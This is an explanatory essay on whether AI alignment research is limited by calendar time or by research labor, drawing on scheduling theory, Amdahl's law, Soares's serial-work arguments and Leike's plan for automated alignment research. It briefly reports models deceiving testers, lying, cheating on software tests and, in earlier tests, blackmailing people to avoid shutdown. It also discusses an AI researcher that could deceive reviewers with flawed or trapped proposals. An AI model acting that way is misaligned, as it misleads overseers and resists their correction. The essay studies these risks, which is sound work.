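# Does AI alignment progress depend on calendar time or on the amount of research labor?

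## Researcher-years, calendar time and steps that cannot be split

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody can check them. The problem is unsolved for systems much more capable than people, and researchers disagree about what kind of effort would solve it. Some think it requires new concepts, human understanding, checking and experience with real systems, and that these slow steps must happen in sequence, so the work would take years however many people or machines joined in. Others think that large numbers of fast AI systems doing research could complete decades of this work in months.

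Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) reported that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI systems start improving themselves. Whether that can work in the time available depends on how much of alignment research a larger or faster workforce can speed up. Project managers and computer designers have faced the same problem, and their tools are useful here.

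### What alignment researchers do

Part of the work is conceptual. Researchers have to decide what would count as an aligned system and what evidence could show that a system is aligned. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith uses "conceptual alignment research" for work that experiments and formal methods cannot readily evaluate. Much of the rest is experimental. Researchers train models, put them in contrived situations, and examine the records of their behavior and their internal activity. Someone then has to check the results and decide what they imply, and a developer has to change how it trains or releases its models.

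AI already does much of the experimental work. Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude now produced almost all of the research code, ran most standard experiments on its own and did most of the transcript reading. Leike added that the researchers spent only a very small fraction of their time on decisions of research taste, meaning judgment about what is worth trying.

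Results are harder to check in alignment research than in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. A capabilities developer trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment researchers lack an equivalent signal, because they cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Alignment researchers rely instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings. They must combine this evidence into a safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely the system is to be dangerously misaligned.

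The pace of alignment progress matters relative to the pace of capabilities progress, because an alignment method is of little use if it arrives a year after the system it was meant for. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes two feedback loops, one in which AI systems drive further progress in capabilities and one in which safe access to AI systems helps make the next ones safe. Alignment can fall further behind even if both loops accelerate, as it would if AI labor made capabilities research twenty times faster and alignment research ten times faster.

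### The critical path

A researcher-year is the work that one researcher does in a year. A hundred researchers supply a hundred researcher-years in one calendar year, while a single researcher would need a century. You cannot tell from a total of researcher-years which steps had to wait for others.

Schedulers deal with this by finding the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, which sets its shortest possible duration. *Best Practice 6* in the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide gives an example from the interior of a new house. Laying the floors takes 6 working days. One crew then fits the kitchen cabinets in 2 days while another fits the laundry room cabinets in 1. When both rooms are ready, a plumber spends 3 days setting the fixtures. The steps add up to 12 days of work, but the job takes 11 because the two cabinet crews work at the same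 time. The critical path consists of the floors, the kitchen cabinets and the plumbing.

Ten more carpenters in the laundry room would save no time. If they went to the kitchen instead and cut that job from 2 days to half a day, the house would be ready only one day sooner, because the plumber would then have to wait for the laundry room, which would have replaced the kitchen on the critical path. GAO warns schedulers to expect such shifts, and adds that a step's importance is a poor guide to whether it is on the critical path. Even a mundane step like staff training can delay the finish date.

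Some steps take the same time however many people work on them. Builders, for example, must let a concrete wall cure before they remove the forms. Schedulers call this wait a lag, which GAO's *Lags and Leads* defines as the passage of time between two activities, with no effort or resources attached. A research team may also have to wait for a training run to finish or a legal deadline to pass. This fixed waiting time matters far more when the workers are machines.

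### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s some computer designers expected the next great gains in speed to come from connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that sequential work would limit those gains. About 40% of executed instructions went on "housekeeping", the management of data, which appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought designers might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. If 20% of the instructions remained sequential, a computer with many processors could run at most five times as fast as one with a single processor. Even the deeper cut would raise that limit only to about seven times. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

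The paper has no equations. Lawlor, in *Parallel Performance Analysis*, a university lecture, derives the formula that now carries Amdahl's name in a few lines. Let the whole job take one worker one unit of time. Call the share of it that can be divided *p*, and the number of workers *n*. The share that cannot be divided, 1 − *p*, takes as long as it did before, while the divided share now takes *p*/*n*. The speedup is the old duration over the new one:

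speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If nine tenths of a job can be divided (*p* = 0.9), ten workers finish it 5.3 times faster than one, and a hundred finish it 9.2 times faster. A thousand workers finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, times faster. Adding more workers brings the speedup closer to 10 but never past it. In the team of a thousand, 999 people have nothing to do for 99% of the project while one person works through the tenth that cannot be divided.

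The formula still overstates how much large teams can do, because it assumes that splitting up the work takes no extra effort. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver only 1.8 times the performance. Research teams can also duplicate each other's discoveries, a problem the economist Phil Trammell describes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second team that makes the same discovery doesn't increase the number of discoveries.

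In other cases Amdahl's law is too pessimistic, because it holds the size of the job fixed, and people who get more workers often take on a bigger job. In a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that when the problem grows with the machine, the sequential part can become negligible and large numbers of processors very efficient. An alignment team with a thousand times the labor could test a method in thousands of situations instead of a handful, which would give it much better evidence. But that evidence might not come any sooner if each round of testing depends on the results of the last.

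The value of *p* can also change as tools improve. Trammell imagines a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so more of the work could be divided among them. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents.

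### More copies, faster thinking, better thinking

AI can add to research effort if a developer runs more copies of a system, runs each copy faster, or builds a system that thinks better. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with all three advantages. AutomatedCorp has the same computing power as an ordinary leading AI company, but it has 50 times the workforce, 50 years of working time for each of the ordinary company's years, and only world-class researchers. Their best guess, which concerns capabilities research, is that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms about 20 times faster. Fifty times the staff with 50 times the time makes 2,500 times the working hours, so even Greenblatt and Lifland, who argue for a large acceleration, expect speed to increase far less than labor.

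Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes more sharply between adding workers and making them faster in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026). If a company would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or giving them up to have every employee do everything four times faster, Greenblatt calls the effect of the tools a fourfold *serial* labor acceleration. If it would be equally happy giving them up for four times as many employees of the same skill, the acceleration is fourfold but *parallel*, and Greenblatt considers it worth much less. One reason is Amdahl's law, since extra workers speed up only the part of a job that can be divided, whereas faster workers also speed up the steps that cannot be split.

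The formula needs two more quantities to show this. Let *s* be the factor by which each worker thinks and acts faster than a human researcher, and let *w* be the share of the original job that consists of fixed waiting, which neither numbers nor quick minds can shorten. Then

speedup = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *p* − *w*)/*s* + *p*/(*s* × *n*))

The waiting stays as it was. The thinking that must happen in sequence shrinks by the factor *s*, and the divisible work shrinks by *s* and by *n*. Keep *p* at 0.9 and the workforce at a thousand, and let everybody think ten times faster. With no waiting at all, the new duration is 0.01 + 0.00009 of the old, a speedup of about 99. Now let 2% of the original job be waiting. The duration becomes 0.02 + 0.008 + 0.00009, and the speedup drops to about 36. For a project that would take a single human researcher ten years, the results look like this:

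| Workers (*n*) | Speed of thought (*s*) | Waiting share (*w*) | Speedup | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 or 0.02 | 5.3 | 23 months |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 or 0.02 | 9.9 | 12 months |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 99 | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 36 | 15 weeks |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 48 | 11 weeks |

At human speed, the waiting makes no difference to the result, because it is part of the tenth that nobody can divide. It matters only when thinking gets faster. Waiting made up a fiftieth of the original ten years, but it takes up more than 10 weeks of the 15-week version. Even faster thinking would help little, because no value of *s* can raise the speedup above 50.

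The same amount of labor can also save more time when it comes from faster workers rather than more workers. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine a company run entirely by AI copies that work 30 times faster than people. Replacing one human worker with 30 such copies would supply 900 times the labor and, with *p* = 0.9 and no waiting, finish the work about 231 times as fast. Nine hundred workers at human speed would supply the same labor but finish only 9.9 times as fast. With the 2% of waiting added back, the AI copies would finish about 42 times as fast.

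The formula has no separate variable for better thinking, because better thinking changes the job itself. A researcher with good judgment may need two rounds of experiments where a mediocre one needs four, and each round avoided also removes its waiting time. In the earlier case with a speedup of 36, ten times as many workers would leave the speedup at 36. If better choices halved the waiting and changed nothing else, it would rise to about 55. How far AI judgment can improve in this way is an open question, but an argument based only on the number of AI researchers, or only on their speed, leaves out the one factor that can reduce the waiting.

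### Thinking in sequence and waiting

People who call alignment research "serial" may therefore mean either of two things. Some steps are serial because one thought depends on another, as when a researcher must understand why an approach failed before deciding what to try next. A mind that runs ten times faster finishes a chain of such thoughts in a tenth of the time. Other steps are serial because something has to happen outside the researcher's head. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives examples from outside the laboratory: more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or move an election ahead of the date a constitution sets. Showing that alignment needs long chains of reasoning does not show that it needs years, unless people have to do the reasoning or some steps involve waiting.

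A wait is "fixed" if it does not depend on the number or speed of the researchers, but better equipment may still shorten it. For example, training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, as Trammell notes. More chips do not shorten that sequence, but faster chips do.

It also depends on who performs the step. Review by an AI system speeds up along with the rest of the AI work, but when a person has to do the review, every AI system that needs the verdict must wait. At Anthropic, human code review had become a new bottleneck by the second quarter of 2026, when the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. The small fraction of time that Leike's colleagues spend on matters of taste could become a bottleneck too. If it were a twentieth of the work and stayed at human speed, the team would become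 at most twenty times faster, even if machines did the rest instantly.

Governments and AI companies can try to give alignment research more calendar time by delaying more capable systems, or try to get more research done in the time available by automating it. The policy question is whether success at one would reduce the need for the other or make the other more valuable.

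## The case that alignment needs slow, serial work

In 2022 and 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published two short essays on why alignment might run out of calendar time long before it ran out of people. According to a fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025), the nonprofit worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe from 2000 to about 2022. Soares's 2022 essay answered AI researchers who admitted that their work made AI more capable but thought it worthwhile because it advanced alignment even more. He thought this was usually a bad trade because it gained researcher-years but lost calendar years, which he expected to be scarcer.

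### A thousand person-years

In Soares's toy model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can do, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also yields 900 person-years.) The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

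Researchers can work on the four serial chunks in parallel, so the whole project takes at least 25 years. Forty people are enough to finish in that time, with four on the serial chunks and 36 on everything else. Adding more people would not make it faster.

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, so the project would finish with a year to spare. A new line of research would complete all 900 divisible person-years of work but bring AGI two years closer. Soares calls this "a death sentence", because when AGI arrived in year 24, nine tenths of the labor would be done but each of the four serial chunks would still be a year short.

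The important quantity in the model is the margin between the arrival of AGI and the end of the longest serial chunk. Research that shortens that margin by two years must also take two years off all four serial chunks to restore it, and no other alignment progress can make up the loss. One reader restated the point using consecutive stages. If alignment needs three stages of at least five years each, it needs at least 15 years. If a project moves AGI from 16 years away to 14, there is no longer time for all three stages, even if the project also cuts the current stage from eight years to seven.

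Soares expected the other side to reply that calendar years would be few near the arrival of AGI but researcher-years would be plentiful, because seeing a misaligned artificial mind would draw the best scientists, and then money, to alignment. He doubted that the world would respond so sensibly. He also doubted that there would be much of a pause in which to do the work, since several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, companies guard their secrets badly and enthusiasts press on. Even if all the talent and money arrived, he argued, relying on them would work only if alignment needed little serial labor.

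The model does not account for how much of capabilities research is serial. If AGI also requires a long stretch of serial work, then people who add to the divisible part of capabilities research barely bring AGI closer, and the trade that Soares attacked does less harm than he supposed. The reader who raised this objection guessed that Soares saw little serial work left in capabilities research. That view amounts to expecting existing methods to reach AGI without fundamentally new insights, and Soares's argument depends on this separate forecast.

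The figures are also invented, as Soares made clear. His actual view was more complicated, and he didn't estimate how much of alignment research is serial. The arithmetic shows how a small serial part can make a project fail, but it isn't evidence that alignment research has such a part.

### Which work is serial

Soares's argument relied on sorting alignment research by how easily it can be divided among people. He thought research closely tied to observing existing systems divides well, because many people can observe at once. His clearest example is a kind of psychology for AI. If developers had built fairly comprehensible minds and had good tools for looking inside them, a large number of people could study what such a mind was thinking and how. He doubted that the field would get that far, but if it did, he could imagine most of the human effort in alignment going into studying the first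 artificial mind.

Work at the other end needs a theory of minds or of optimization, or the right concepts for thinking about them. Soares thought a lot of this work was necessary before anyone could reliably aim an AGI at a chosen task. Most alignment research at the time fell between the two ends.

He had two reasons for thinking that concepts develop slowly. One was that a single person may need years to rework the ideas of a subject. He found it hard to imagine Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without a researcher withdrawing for a few years to do this.

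The other has to do with generations. A field often grows up around a subtly wrong framing, and its members build technical machinery on top of it. Their students learn the machinery, which lets them see the problem clearly, and are still young enough to approach it in a new way. They replace the framing, and the process may begin again. Soares saw this pattern in the history of analysis, metamathematics (the mathematical study of mathematics itself) and quantum physics. He cited Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. A field that needs three such rounds won't complete them in five years, however many researchers it has. Soares considered even the 25 years in his toy model fast.

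A few famous cases, chosen because they fit, are weak evidence for a general claim about how science progresses. Readers of the essays disagreed. One, who had watched several new fields develop, estimated that a field takes 30 or 40 years to mature and could not think of any group that had sped this up. Another had the impression that collaborators had greatly amplified the work of both Einstein and Grothendieck. A third suggested testing the claim by listing important discoveries and looking at how people made them.

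The two reasons also have very different consequences once the researchers are not human. A faster thinker can do one person's years of thinking in less time. At 50 times human speed, 25 years of thinking takes six months, provided that none of it has to wait for the outside world. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for a generation to grow up, but that wait is a fact about people, and Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky now treat it as one. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they mention the saying that science advances "one funeral at a time" and argue that this is not a limit imposed by nature, but a result of people not being careful or self-aware enough to do better. They also cite Einstein, but to show how little evidence a good enough mind needs, since he found general relativity by thinking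 hard, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites.

Another objection is that nobody can cleanly separate serial work from divisible work in advance. A funder who wants to favor serial work has to know which work is serial, and that knowledge may come from divisible research. If theorists discover that their definition of a goal is wrong only after thousands of observations of existing models, those observations were on the critical path all along, and finishing them sooner would have sped up the whole project. This objection weakens Soares's advice more than his model. His arithmetic still holds if a long serial chunk exists, but people who can't identify that chunk may sacrifice divisible work that it depends on.

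### Researchers who do not stack

Soares's second essay, from February 2023, draws on his experience of the field. He says researchers "stack" if four times as many skilled people finish a job in about a quarter of the time. Alignment researchers did not seem to him to stack. Whenever someone arrived with the skill and drive to lead research, they pursued their own direction. He saw no synergy between the research programs of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. John Wentworth's arrival had not really sped up either program, and Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy had each started on a different approach. Soares thought that good support and one or two like-minded colleagues might make a research leader twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to take it in the same direction, and had failed.

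He did not think anyone was doing anything wrong. The space of possible approaches is enormous, few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and each new intuition is likely to lead in a new direction. But it worried him, because if every one of these programs would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, the solution would arrive 30 years after the first person began, whether five people or five hundred were working.

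Five names and some failed attempts at coordination are not much evidence either. One reader observed that good researchers are rarely good managers, and that anyone trying to combine teams should expect to fail many times before succeeding. Another blamed incentives. Academic journals won't publish a reinvention, which more or less forces conventional researchers to build on each other's work, whereas the online forums where alignment researchers posted rewarded people for formalizing their own ideas. On either account, alignment researchers' failure to combine their efforts is a habit that a better-run field could change.

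Soares's description misses a weaker kind of stacking. People who enter the field late don't have to examine every plausible idea from scratch, because others have already partly explored those ideas and written up what they found. This mostly helps later researchers rather than people working at the same time, so it speeds up progress but leaves it serial.

### Engineering in wartime

Soares took his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics. One critic replied that almost no other human activities are so serial, and that engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. A defender of Soares answered that he chose those examples deliberately, because alignment is not yet an engineering problem. The defender argued that nobody can yet say, even in principle, what solving alignment would involve, but that if somebody invented a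 framework that made this clear, an enormous number of engineers could work on it in parallel.

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, fits this answer fairly well. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project to the Manhattan Project* describes it as much more engineering and practical chemistry than pure science. Its success is evidence of what many talented people can do with known physics, but much weaker evidence of how to discover that physics. AI now provides a faster example of labor applied to a well-posed question. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's model developed its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow over a weekend.

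People also remember the crash programs that worked. Another participant in the discussion contrasted the Apollo program with efforts that absorbed a great deal of talent and never flew, including Project Orion, a spacecraft to be propelled by nuclear explosions, and the National Aero-Space Plane. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project also failed, and none of these projects had looked like a stupid idea at the start.

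A harder objection for Soares's side is that alignment may not need the kind of framework they have in mind. Developers built capable AI largely by trial and adjustment, without a theory of intelligence, and some critics expected alignment to go the same way. One of them added that if alignment needed decades of conceptual work, humanity was probably lost anyway, so it made sense to bet that it didn't. That may be a sound way to choose what to work on, but it isn't evidence that alignment can be solved without those decades of work. The reasoning also fails as a way to choose if governments can delay AI, because the decades might then be available.

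### Many bets

The most serious reply to the stacking essay is that researchers do go in different directions, but that this is an advantage. Most directions probably lead nowhere, and nobody can tell which until someone has tried them, so having more researchers raises the chance that someone is pursuing a good one.

How much this helps depends on how unequal the directions are. Let each have a value *X*, and let the chance that *X* exceeds some level *x* be *x*^(−*a*), for any *x* above 1. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution. The exponent *a* sets how fast the chance of a great success falls away, and a small *a* means a "heavy tail", in which a few directions are worth vastly more than the rest. Among *n* independent directions, the number that one should expect to exceed *x* is *n* × *x*^(−*a*). The best of them typically lies near the level where this number has dropped to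 one:

best value ≈ *n*^(1/*a*)

When *a* = 2, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the best result. The table gives the improvement factor for other cases.

| Increase in researchers | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 32 | 10 |

A commenter who had once simulated such bets found that the best result grew almost in proportion to the number of bets, which corresponds to an *a* close to 1. If the tail is thin and the chance of exceeding *x* falls off exponentially, the best result grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so going from 100 directions to 400 improves it by about 30%. Nobody knows which of these curves describes alignment research.

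All of this concerns how good the best result is, not when it arrives. The commenter with the simulation conceded that Soares's point still holds if every bet needs a minimum time to produce results. For example, with a thousand directions and *a* = 2, the best is about 32 times as valuable as a typical bet. But if none of them yields anything before year 30 and AGI comes in year 24, the thousand researchers will have no results when it arrives.

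Another reader suggested that if each bet is a project that takes 30 years on average, and the durations follow an exponential distribution, the first of *n* projects should finish after 30/*n* years. Four separate projects would then deliver in seven and a half years, the same as four people sharing one project without any loss. The math is right, but an exponential distribution makes success as likely in a project's first month as in any later month it reaches, which is a strange way for a theory to develop. If every project instead takes at least ten years, with the time beyond that exponentially distributed and the average still 30, the expected wait becomes 10 + 20/*n* years. That is 15 years for four projects and a little over ten for a hundred, and no number of projects brings it below ten.

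The minimum time may differ from one path to the next, as Soares allowed, and this is where having many researchers could help most. If one direction in a hundred could succeed within ten years, a hundred researchers choosing independently would have a 63% chance that at least one of them picks such a path, and three hundred would have a 95% chance. Soares would answer that the first generation may be unable to recognize the short paths because it has not yet had the failures that would point to them. In that case the chance of picking one is far below one in a hundred, and more researchers of the same generation will not find them.

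The many-bets reply also depends on someone being able to recognize the winning bet, which its defenders mostly took for granted. If nobody can tell a good alignment theory from a bad one, a developer has to pick more or less at random, and a random pick from a thousand bets is no better on average than a single bet. Soares and Yudkowsky now make a similar argument about AI.

### What MIRI argues now

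MIRI has given up on finishing alignment research before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) on the present course. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy, and that it hoped for international agreements to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time". Its Agent Foundations team left that summer to work independently. Soares had favored the team's kind of theoretical work in 2022 as more serial than most, but he and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about it. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on governance at MIRI, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under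 which governments would halt dangerous advances in capabilities until development could continue without such risks. MIRI's publications were still mainly about policy in the autumn of 2026, and included a memo that collects Chinese statements on global AI governance.

Serial time is no longer the main reason that Soares and Yudkowsky give, though all this fits an argument from it. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, another page on the book's website (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), they write that the difficulty comes from "the lethality of mistakes" as well as the lack of time. Science usually corrects itself only after evidence refutes a favorite theory. Astronomers agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, and gave up the idea only after Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. With superintelligence, Soares and Yudkowsky argue, the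 refutation would kill everybody. They think humanity would probably succeed with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer with three hundred years and no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

This is a much more pessimistic claim than the one from 2022. Three hundred years would have been ample in the toy model. Soares and Yudkowsky now think delay is necessary but nowhere near sufficient. One participant in the online debate who shares their worries disagrees, and would feel mostly good about a hundred years of preparation even with a single attempt at the end. The lack of retries would matter less if experiments on today's models could safely provide decisive evidence, as observing Galileo's moons did. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt they can, because they expect an AI's behavior to change as it becomes smarter and gains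 new options.

Soares and Yudkowsky's objection to having AI do the research also doesn't depend on serial time. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that solving alignment seems to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that human scientists have gained only a little of it in seventy years. An AI able to supply that understanding would also be smart enough to be dangerous and to deceive. Its developers couldn't tell a correct solution from a mistaken one or a trap. Even if they rejected every proposal in which they found a flaw, the AI could keep producing proposals until one was too complicated for them to fault. Soares and Yudkowsky add that the field has a poor record of sorting good plans from bad even when humans write all the plans, nobody is trying to fool anyone, and there are years to think.

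A faster AI researcher does not answer these objections. In the toy model, a sufficiently fast mind could get through the 25-year chunks in time, but here the ability to do that work makes the mind unsafe to rely on. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, describes a way around this in which developers would first create AI agents as trustworthy as the most competent and honest people alive, then direct them to solve the remaining alignment problems. Another participant objected that an AI people can trust with a year of unsupervised research sounds more like a solution to alignment than a step toward one. They disagree over whether trust can start with small, checkable tasks and grow from there, and knowing the length of the critical path would not resolve this.

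Speed still matters to MIRI's side in other ways. In the online discussion of *The Problem* in August 2025, a defender of the essay agreed that research on controlling AI systems was important and more likely to succeed if progress was gradual, but feared that events would move too fast for it. The plan that Soares and Yudkowsky find most promising is to use biotechnology to produce people somewhat more able than Einstein, who would share ordinary human motives and might notice their own errors before events exposed them. Even a large number of such researchers, they write, would need years or decades to solve alignment, and could not win a race against AI companies six years from superintelligence.

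## The case that many fast AI researchers can compress the work

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed leaving most of alignment research to AI. He reasoned that humans can currently solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and aligning AI permanently may not be one of them. But they might be able to build a minimal viable product, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. This first system would not need access to the open internet or the power to act in the world. It would not have to tell its developers everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something useful.

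Leike did not think people had to find Soares's new concepts first. Existing training methods, which reward a model for answers people approve of, might be enough for the first system, which could then find the concepts.

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led a new "Superalignment" team. According to the podcast AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), they gave themselves four years to solve alignment for superintelligence by building a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and having it solve the rest. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, welcomed OpenAI's promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured, but its author could not see how the plan made the hard parts easier.

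The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. This is a reason to be wary of relying on a company's promises, but it is little evidence about whether the plan could work, because the work had hardly begun. Leike moved to Anthropic, where his team has the same goal.

By 2026 Leike thought an automated alignment researcher was in sight. In *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that it increasingly looks solvable, he explains that he had been getting nervous early in 2025. Developers were training models much more heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, with some worrying results. OpenAI's o1 often deceived its testers, o3 lied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on software tests. Later that year Anthropic found that simple additions to the training data could remove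 such faults. Most earlier models had been willing to blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. From Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 onward, the rate of this kind of misbehavior in Anthropic's models was essentially zero.

That is quick progress on a problem that some researchers had expected to need a new theory. But Leike admits that the main measure of this progress is very imperfect. In it, one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and a third judges the result. He also calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

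### From one AI researcher to a solution

The argument for compression starts from a shortage of researchers. In 2022 Leike's team had more promising projects than staff to pursue them, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also argued that far fewer people worked on the problem than outsiders supposed. Training a researcher takes years, but a company can buy computing power at once. If AI can do the research, the company can use that computing power to make progress on alignment.

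At first, AI seems to have relieved the shortage only a little. Around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If 75 people with the tools do as much as 100 without them, each person gets about 1.3 times as much done. At 10%, the figure is about 1.1. In Greenblatt's terms this is a small parallel acceleration, although the models have improved a good deal since.

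Copies of an AI researcher are also cheap to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the cost of an hour's work by one AI agent at $22, including the models it trained. The agents had done better than two human researchers on a problem with a clear score. Anthropic drew the broader conclusion that AI systems may lack research taste, but if experiments cost little, they can try enough ideas to find by brute force what a person with good taste would have found by judgment. Leike's similar fallback is to let the models try many things, filter out the dull results, and have them repeat the interesting ones many times.

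Some people who favor automating alignment research doubt that having more AI researchers can make up for poorer judgment. An online summary of Greenblatt's views, posted in September 2026, assumes that an AI noticeably worse than people at conceptual reasoning would be inadequate, because nobody can break a conceptual problem into pieces that weaker AIs can finish. Its author therefore wants developers to work on conceptual reasoning in particular, so that a smaller and safer model could do the research. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, thinks this would backfire. On this view, today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and they are safe largely because they reason too poorly about conceptual questions to turn their misalignment into a coherent plan. If so, the ability that would make an AI a good alignment theorist would also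 make it more dangerous.

Leike then argues that the AI only has to match good human researchers. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an AI of equal ability, and it could work faster and run in many copies. Human researchers should also be able to follow its work, since it would be in their own field.

Using AI researchers to compress the work also requires recognizing which of it is good. Leike told 80,000 Hours that judging work is easier than generating it for many tasks, including alignment research. In 2022 he had asked readers to imagine the best of a hundred alignment ideas from a future language model, and then the best of a million. He answered doubters that if people can't recognize a good proposal from a model, they can't recognize one from a human either, so human research would be stuck as well.

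In the discussion that followed, Leike conceded that people would probably not manage to reject every bad proposal unaided. He hoped that AI systems that point out flaws would help reviewers. He also noted that rejecting good proposals is a less serious error than accepting bad ones, because if reviewers reject 99 out of 100 good proposals, the developer can generate a hundred times as many. Generating more proposals does not stop reviewers from accepting bad ones, and many critics consider this the weakest step in the argument.

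Finally, the AI researcher aligns its successor. Leike said in 2023 that he had no idea how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and didn't think anyone else did. But he thought that aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier, and that doing this repeatedly might be enough. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny set out what AI systems would need to be good at before people could rely on them in this way, including aligning the next generation, making good strategic decisions, and buying more time for alignment work. They would defer to models only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable models are harder to trust.

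Such a chain needs each step to be very reliable. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next, and nobody can repair a failure. The chance of ten successes in a row is then about 60%, or about 90% if each step has a 99% chance. The odds at each step might improve because each generation is better at research than the last, or get worse because each successor is harder to understand.

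### Decades of work in three months

The September 2026 summary also contains the boldest estimate of how far AI could compress the work. It describes a responsible AI company whose reckless rival is perhaps three months from a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software at an explosive rate without needing more chips. To deal with the rival, the company must build extremely powerful AI itself. Doing so safely might take breakthroughs in machine learning, the theory of agency and philosophy. The summary's guess is that these would amount to 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress. Fitting that into three months would require a speedup of 100 to 500 times.

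The author gets there with three main factors. AI systems would think 50 times faster than people. They would work around the clock, which is worth another factor of 3. And the company could go from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AI researchers, which the author counts as only a 10- to 20-fold gain because large teams are less efficient. The product is 1,500 to 3,000, comfortably more than the 500 required. But the factors do not all act on the same kinds of work:

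| Factor | Sequential thinking | Divisible work | Fixed waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thought | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Working around the clock | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 times as many researchers | 1 | 10 to 20 | 1 |
| All three | 150 | 1,500 to 3,000 | 1 |

If the whole job were a single chain of thought, only the factor of 150 would count. Three months would then allow 37.5 years of thinking, which covers the low end of the estimate, but 125 years of sequential thinking would take ten months. The 150 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, but Greenblatt and Lifland's 50-fold figure for AutomatedCorp was for *working time*, which already includes nights and weekends. If the 50 in this estimate means the same thing, three months allow only 12.5 years of sequential thinking, which is less than even the low end requires.

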